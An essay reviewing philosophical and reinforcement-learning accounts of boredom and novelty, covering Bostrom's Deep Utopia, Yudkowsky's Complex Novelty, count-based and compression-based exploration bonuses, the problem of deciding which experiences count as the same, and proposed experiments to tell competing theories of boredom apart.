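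Within the toy theory, these results weaken the case against editing. For an ideal agent with a fixed lifespan, raising c from −1 to +1 would make every step feel better and leave all its actions and options unchanged. Someone who thinks that feelings matter at all should presumably welcome this. Raising c could do harm if the agent learns imperfectly, because it might stop looking too soon. The essay's other arguments are similar, namely that people should not remove something before they understand what it is for, and that contented people would cut themselves off from further growth.

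*Utopic Nightmares* largely accepted this, and answered that people could wait until they understood the consequences, since with complete knowledge they could recognise whether they were stuck. Another commenter thought that people could recognise this only by moving far enough away from their current position, and that in a changing world the best position may not stay the best. Both are good reasons to keep exploring, but they treat boredom as a means. A third suggestion was to leave boredom alone and fill the world with interesting things, just as one can prevent pain by preventing injuries.

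### Feeling interested and being worth interest

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose and human nature is fully malleable. The feeling of boredom would be a minor technical problem there, because engineers could make anyone feel fascinated by anything without giving them anything new to be fascinated by. Bostrom is more concerned with whether what people do and experience would deserve their interest. *Book Review*, a discussion of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the worry as being that people would be mistaken in feeling happy and full of meaning.

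Bostrom considers several explanations of why people value interestingness. One, which resembles Yudkowsky's, is that people's ancestors gained knowledge and skills by seeking out new information and varied challenges, and their descendants came to want these things for their own sake. Bostrom predicts that objective interestingness will peak around the time machines become superintelligent, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then fall well below its present level because the most important discoveries will already have been made.

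He does not think life after this would have to be tedious. It could be like a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from a fixed set of rules. People could also rely on pleasures that do not run out. A reader may exhaust Shakespeare after decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on one's 200th birthday, might be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. If even art ran out, people could adjust their standards of interest so that finer distinctions counted as new. Adjusting the standards would also be a form of editing, and it would make "objective" interest depend on a standard that people can change when it becomes inconvenient.

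Bostrom also jokes that his lectures can't be as interesting to his students as a toy xylophone was when they were one. Babies learn faster than anyone relative to what they already know. If the rate of learning were the measure of a good life, infancy would be the best part and life would decline from there. He suggests that being able to understand more sophisticated things may partly compensate adults for this. Learning progress may therefore explain what holds someone's attention without measuring how much the experience is worth.

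In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said that plain pleasure, though intellectually uninteresting, might be the most important single thing about a utopian future. He would add pleasure taken in beauty or in understanding truths, as well as artificial purposes. A golfer's goal, for example, is not only to get a ball into 18 holes but to do it with a club. People in a solved world could likewise choose goals that ruled out asking a machine to do the work. Such goals would keep them busy, but that doesn't settle whether they would lose anything by pursuing the same one forever.

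In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) notes that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for a lack of meaning but does not defend an account of how to weigh one kind of value against another. Without such an account, we can't say how much pleasure would compensate for a given loss of interest, or whether any amount would.

*god mode is boring musings on interestingness* tries to isolate that loss with a thought experiment called the Pod, in which a hundred thousand monks will stay forever in the highest state of meditative bliss and nothing else happens. The essay compares this with a world described by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which an enormous number of people live in only mild contentment. Most people find Parfit's world repugnant, and the essay argues that they are reacting mainly to its monotony and only secondarily to its low level of happiness. The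 Pod is monotonous but blissful, so someone who also finds it repugnant seems to value something besides how people feel.

That reaction is weaker evidence than it looks. People who picture the Pod may imagine how bored they would be in it, but the monks are not bored. The essay's other complaint, that the Pod offers nothing to tell a story about, matters more to a reader than to a monk. Asking people who had tried both kinds of life would not help much either. Those whose boredom had been edited out would probably say that nothing was missing, and those who still had it would probably disagree, so their answers would only show who still cared about novelty.

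## Deciding what counts as the same thing again, and other gaps in the formulas

A designer who wants an agent to seek novelty has to decide which experiences count as new, and any formula that counts repetitions requires a similar decision. The recommender algorithms counted genres or activities because their designers chose those units. A satiation stock for curry treats Tuesday's curry and Thursday's as the same thing.

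### One level in a thousand colours

A common bonus for exploring is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in a situation. Suppose someone plays one level of a video game 1,000 times, and the game changes the exact shade of the pixels each time. The bonus depends on how one groups the plays:

| What counts as the same | Bonus for the 1,000th play | Total for all 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|
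| Only an identical image | 1 | 1,000 |
| The same level in the same main colour, with ten main colours used equally | 0.1 | 186 |
| The same level in any colour | 0.03 | 62 |

The formula gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that if there are more possible experiences than an agent can ever have, a bonus based on counting depends entirely on how those experiences are grouped.

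Deciding what counts as the same observation causes trouble in practice. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested a program in a dungeon game that earned a bonus only for observations it had not yet seen in the current episode. The observations included a step counter, so every one was new and the program failed completely. When the researchers counted only the player's position, the program solved a task with several rooms but failed one called Freeze. Counting only the game's text messages reversed these results. The researchers expect a household robot to have the same problem with clocks, television pictures and trees moving outside the window.

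A grouping can also be too coarse. Some programs shorten each observation to a code and count the codes, but *Adventurer* (2025) notes that very different observations may then get the same code. Even identical observations can belong to different situations, since a locked door looks the same before and after the player finds the key. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes more generally that two common bonuses judge novelty from the current observation, although in a partly hidden world the relevant input is a summary of the history.

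The designer also has to decide whether to count over the agent's whole life or start again in each episode. According to *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), the better choice depends on both the environment and the features used to measure novelty.

### Novelty at the middle levels

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky suggests that an experience is new if it can still teach the learner something. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character who has altered his own mind to love woodwork has carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky could imagine learning something from carving the first leg, but not the last. Someone's first Rubik's Cube may teach them that a sequence of moves can work as a single tool, but a larger cube will probably teach them nothing as fundamental. On this view, sameness depends on the learner, and Yudkowsky jokes that the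 carver could make every leg exciting by becoming so bad at generalising that each one was a new challenge.

People learn nothing new from breathing, but they would not want to get bored with it. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that novelty should matter at the middle levels of description, which include games, books and jobs. At the lowest level are activities such as breathing or the switching of transistors, which have so few variations that one can't avoid repeating them. Everything else depends on these. At the highest level are activities such as thinking, or changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, which stay the same in outline but allow an immense variety of particular thoughts. A scientist would be making a mistake if she got bored with evidence and began to believe whatever she read online.

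Yudkowsky uses a conscious chess program to illustrate the danger of applying boredom at the wrong level. The program enjoys every game because the opponents and positions keep changing. Then it gains access to its own code and watches the same routine order the moves, evaluate the positions and pick the best move in every game. All chess might now seem the same to it. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that could edit itself might reasonably exclude this level from boredom, just as people don't get bored with breathing.

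Some readers thought these exemptions were unnecessary. One argued that people don't tire of making Mario jump because jumping is only a means of getting through the level, and that the same goes for breathing. But filling envelopes is also only a means, and it is boring. The same reader suggested that people get bored only with conscious activities. This works better, since filling envelopes takes attention and breathing usually doesn't, and it covers both ends of Yudkowsky's scale. But it doesn't specify which of the activities that take attention count as the same.

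Other readers mentioned people who happily go bowling or play the same racing game thousands of times. Perhaps these people notice small differences that others miss, or enjoy being with different people each time. Another reader objected that "novelty" loses its ordinary meaning if it can include watching the same film again. This is a good objection, because without a separate test of what people notice, one can always describe a repeated activity as new at some level. Elpidorou adds that some religious rituals, musical performances and comedy routines gain meaning from repetition, so even a correct count of repetitions would not show whether someone is bored.

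Yudkowsky accepts that other minds could group experiences differently. He imagines aliens satisfied by a slightly different shade of pixel, and others who would look at one day of one human life and not bother with the rest. The middle levels therefore depend partly on human values, and he gives no procedure for finding them. His proposal concerns how boredom should work in the long run, and he expects the brain's actual boredom to rely on cruder measures of repetition and predictability.

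### Can a program work out the grouping?

Henaff and colleagues group observations by what the agent can affect, using features learned as in Pathak and colleagues' method. Their program achieved the best results to date on 16 dungeon tasks. Such a program should treat the thousand plays as one level if the game changes its own colours, but it may count the colours as new if the player picks them from a menu. It might also ignore the night sky, which astronomers find interesting although they can't affect it.

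Their bonus measures how unusual an observation's features are, so it doesn't need exact repeats. In the simplest case, where the features vary separately, it is

bonus = Σ (feature)² / (λ + sum of its past squares)

where λ is a small constant, say 0.1. Suppose that layout has had the value 1 and colour the value 0 in each of 100 plays. If a new shade has the value 0.1, the next play earns 1/100.1 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.11. If the same shade has the value 0.01, the play earns only 0.011. The choice of grouping has become a choice of scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) lists several other distances that researchers use for this purpose, including the time it takes to get from one state to another.

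*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) describes a program that compares the newest and most familiar states in a sequence and learns which features account for the difference. In the recoloured game it would correctly pick out colour, but this doesn't settle whether colour should matter.

Compression avoids the need for a list of features. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a learner that has compressed its past and then meets something new. The new data may be random relative to what the learner knows, or it may have its own pattern. The most interesting case is when the old and new data help explain each other. Suppose one play takes 10,000 bits to describe and later plays differ only in a random 24-bit shade. Each later play then adds 24 bits that can't be compressed, so the learner makes no progress after the first play. Most players would agree that the later plays are the same level again.

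But suppose the game covers its walls with a different geometric pattern each time, and the learner has to work out each one separately. If a 100-bit formula generates a 5,000-bit pattern, the learner saves 4,900 bits on every play. A player who only wants to reach the exit would still say nothing had changed. This is a milder version of the device that encrypts zeros and then reveals the key.

A stricter approach is to ask what an experience reveals about the world. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day, and a display of random digits and colours. At the start, the agent either keeps the display on or inspects the machine, which turns the display off but reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. With a count-based bonus of the kind in the table, the best policy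 over any period of 64 steps or more is to keep the display on.

Viteri and colleagues rank one policy above another if the first policy's record is enough to imitate the second's in every possible world, but not the reverse. Inspecting the machine ranks above watching the digits, because an agent that inspected the machine can generate random digits by rolling dice, but an agent that watched the digits can't generate the answer about the alarm. By this standard, a recoloured level adds nothing for a player who knows how the game picks its colours. But the comparison sets no limit on computing power, so a thousand chess puzzles would also add nothing for someone who knows the rules.

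### Borrowing human judgement

Some researchers ask a language model, which has learned from human writing, what people would consider new. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave a program 15 interesting tasks in a game of gathering and crafting, mixed with 90 repetitive variations (such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood) and 1,023 tasks that were far too hard.

A program that picked tasks at random learned 3 of the 15. A second program, which picked tasks by its own learning progress, learned 9, because it kept spending time on the variations. A third program also followed learning progress, but was a thousand times less likely to pick tasks that a language model had labelled boring. It learned 14. Counting the repetitive tasks as well, the third program learned 82 and the second learned 55.

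This is good evidence that the right grouping helps a learner. However, the researchers chose in advance which tasks were interesting, so the experiment shows that the language model's judgements matched theirs, not that their grouping was best. Later systems rely on similar judgements. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes one that prompts a model to judge whether a task is "interestingly new" compared with the three most similar ones, and the instructions in *TerraLingua* (2026) forbid the model to reward superficial changes. Neither phrase defines sameness, so the definition is left to the model.

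Borrowing people's judgements of what is interesting works only if people largely agree. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) examined which theorems mathematicians mark as main results, put on lists or give names to. A formula that used the same weights for all three practices kept 91% to 99% of the above-chance predictive power of formulas fitted to each practice separately. No single feature, such as proof length, predicted as well as the combination. This suggests that human interest, at least among mathematicians, is partly predictable but not a single simple quantity. Human interest may still be the wrong guide for a machine. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that an artificial learner can't necessarily learn next from the same things a person could.

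### What a low number leaves out

Even if a model grouped situations perfectly, the low value it assigned to staying with an activity would not be an unpleasant state. Elpidorou's functional theory may seem to close this gap, since it identifies boredom with the role of responding to unsatisfactory mental engagement by prompting a change that could restore satisfactory engagement. Anything that fills this role is boredom, just as anything people can sit on is a chair, whether it is wood or metal. Elpidorou concludes that animals and even machines could be bored.

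Boredom's role involves more than making an agent leave, however. Elpidorou points out that fear also signals an unsatisfactory situation and makes people want to escape, so a number that merely makes an agent leave could equally represent fear. To be bored, the agent must need a kind of engagement that it isn't getting. In people, the unpleasant feeling of boredom motivates escape, while their attention drifts and they start to think of alternatives. Few of the formulas represent any of these features.

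In *The Nature and Value of Boredom*, Elpidorou distinguishes the view that boredom is its function from the weaker view that it merely has one. A program that performed the whole function would be bored by definition on the first view, but might not be on the second. A formula can therefore claim to describe part of what boredom does, but it can't show whether something that does this is bored, because that depends on a philosophical theory the formula can't test.

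The inability to leave is easier to model because it has effects. Someone stuck in a long meeting may turn it into a game or reconsider whether it matters, and Elpidorou expects lasting boredom to give way eventually to apathy or resignation. A model could include such changes of attitude among the agent's actions. It could also distinguish boredom, which on Elpidorou's account drives people to escape, from frustration, which drives them to keep working at an obstacle.

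A single utility function also hides the familiar conflict between what people value and what interests them. Yao (2015), in *Boredom and the Divided Mind*, argues that people are often bored by what they judge best, such as waiting to renew a driving licence, and absorbed by what they judge worthless, such as an inane television show on the night before an important meeting. Suppose a woman values sleep at 10 and the show at 3, but her interest is 1 for sleep and 6 for the show. If value and interest count equally, sleep scores 11 and the show 9, so she goes to bed reluctantly. If interest counts double, the show scores 15 and sleep 12, so she watches it. If a model records only the totals, its users would wrongly conclude that she thought the show was better.

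Yao also argues that boredom can be accurate or mistaken, as perception can. A driver who finds the Nevada desert dull may look more closely and discover that it isn't. Formulas for learning can represent this mistake as an underestimate of what there is to learn. They work less well for John Rawls's example of a mathematician who enjoys counting blades of grass on lawns. If a lawn could equally well have any of 1,024 numbers of blades, counting them provides 10 bits of information, and counting the next lawn provides 10 more. Yao thinks that someone who finds this fascinating is probably missing something about the activity. A formula could reflect that judgment only if it treated counting each lawn as learning the same thing again.

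Fok's *Boredom* describes people who get bored on a holiday they have looked forward to for weeks, even though there is nothing else they would rather do. If her description is right, it counts against explaining all boredom by better alternatives, though people may have vague alternatives in mind that they can't name. Fok draws on the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, who thinks boredom is a desire to escape from what one is supposed to be doing. This would explain why a bored student wastes hours in pointless chat groups instead of reading a good book, and why Fok's own repetitive crochet rarely bores her. None of the formulas includes a term for what the agent is supposed to be doing. One could test its effect by giving two groups the same crochet pattern and the same payment, and telling only one group that they ought to finish it.

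### Three reasons to leave after ten rounds

Suppose someone leaves a task after ten rounds, and n is the number of rounds completed. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Worth of the task | Worth of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | 1 − 0.05n | 0.5 |
| Exhausted learning | 0.5 for the reward + (0.5 − 0.05n) for learning | 0.5 |
| A better alternative | 1 | 0.5 + 0.05n |

In each case the task's advantage is 0.5 − 0.05n, which reaches zero after ten rounds. More observations of people leaving would not help, and neither would ratings of how much they want to leave. An experimenter has to change one thing at a time:

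| Formula | A break, with nothing forgotten or changed | A new rule to learn in the task | A better alternative | A longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Stays longer on return | No change | Leaves sooner, but finds the task no duller | No change, or leaves sooner to let the task recover |
| Information gain or learning progress | No change | Stays longer | No change, unless it offers more to learn | No change |
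| Value of information | No change | Stays longer if the rule could improve a later choice | Leaves sooner, but finds the task no duller | Explores more, here or elsewhere |
| Opportunity cost, with alternatives that drift | Stays longer if the break showed that the alternatives are no better | Stays longer if the rule could improve a later choice | Leaves sooner and finds the task duller | Leaves sooner to check the alternatives |
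| Set point for engagement | Stays longer after a dull break than after an exciting one | Stays longer if the rule is engaging | Finds the task duller only if she now wants more engagement | No change |

These predictions apply to simple versions of the formulas, in which an information-seeker looks one step ahead. People may combine several of the quantities, so an experimenter should test the changes together as well as separately. For example, if a break and a new rule each help, satiation and learning are probably both involved.

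As with Embrey and colleagues' experiment, almost any theory predicts that people will leave sooner for a better alternative. Asking how dull the task has become is more useful, although the answer may simply reflect a contrast with the alternative.

If the colours in a game begin to follow a rule, players may stay longer because they are learning the rule or because the colours make it feel like a different game. The experiment therefore needs a second group, who see colours that change just as much but at random. If only the first group stays longer, learning is the better explanation. If both groups stay equally long, the change of colour was enough, and the experimenter has also learned that these players count the game with changing colours as a different one.

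The timing of discoveries offers another test. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the progress an abstract learner should expect falls exponentially with the time since its last breakthrough. Suppose two groups learn the same eight facts in ten rounds, but one learns the last fact in round four and the other in round nine. After round ten, both groups have played for the same amount of time and have nothing left to learn, so satiation and information gain predict that they will leave at the same time. If people judge interest by how recently they made progress, the second group should stay longer.
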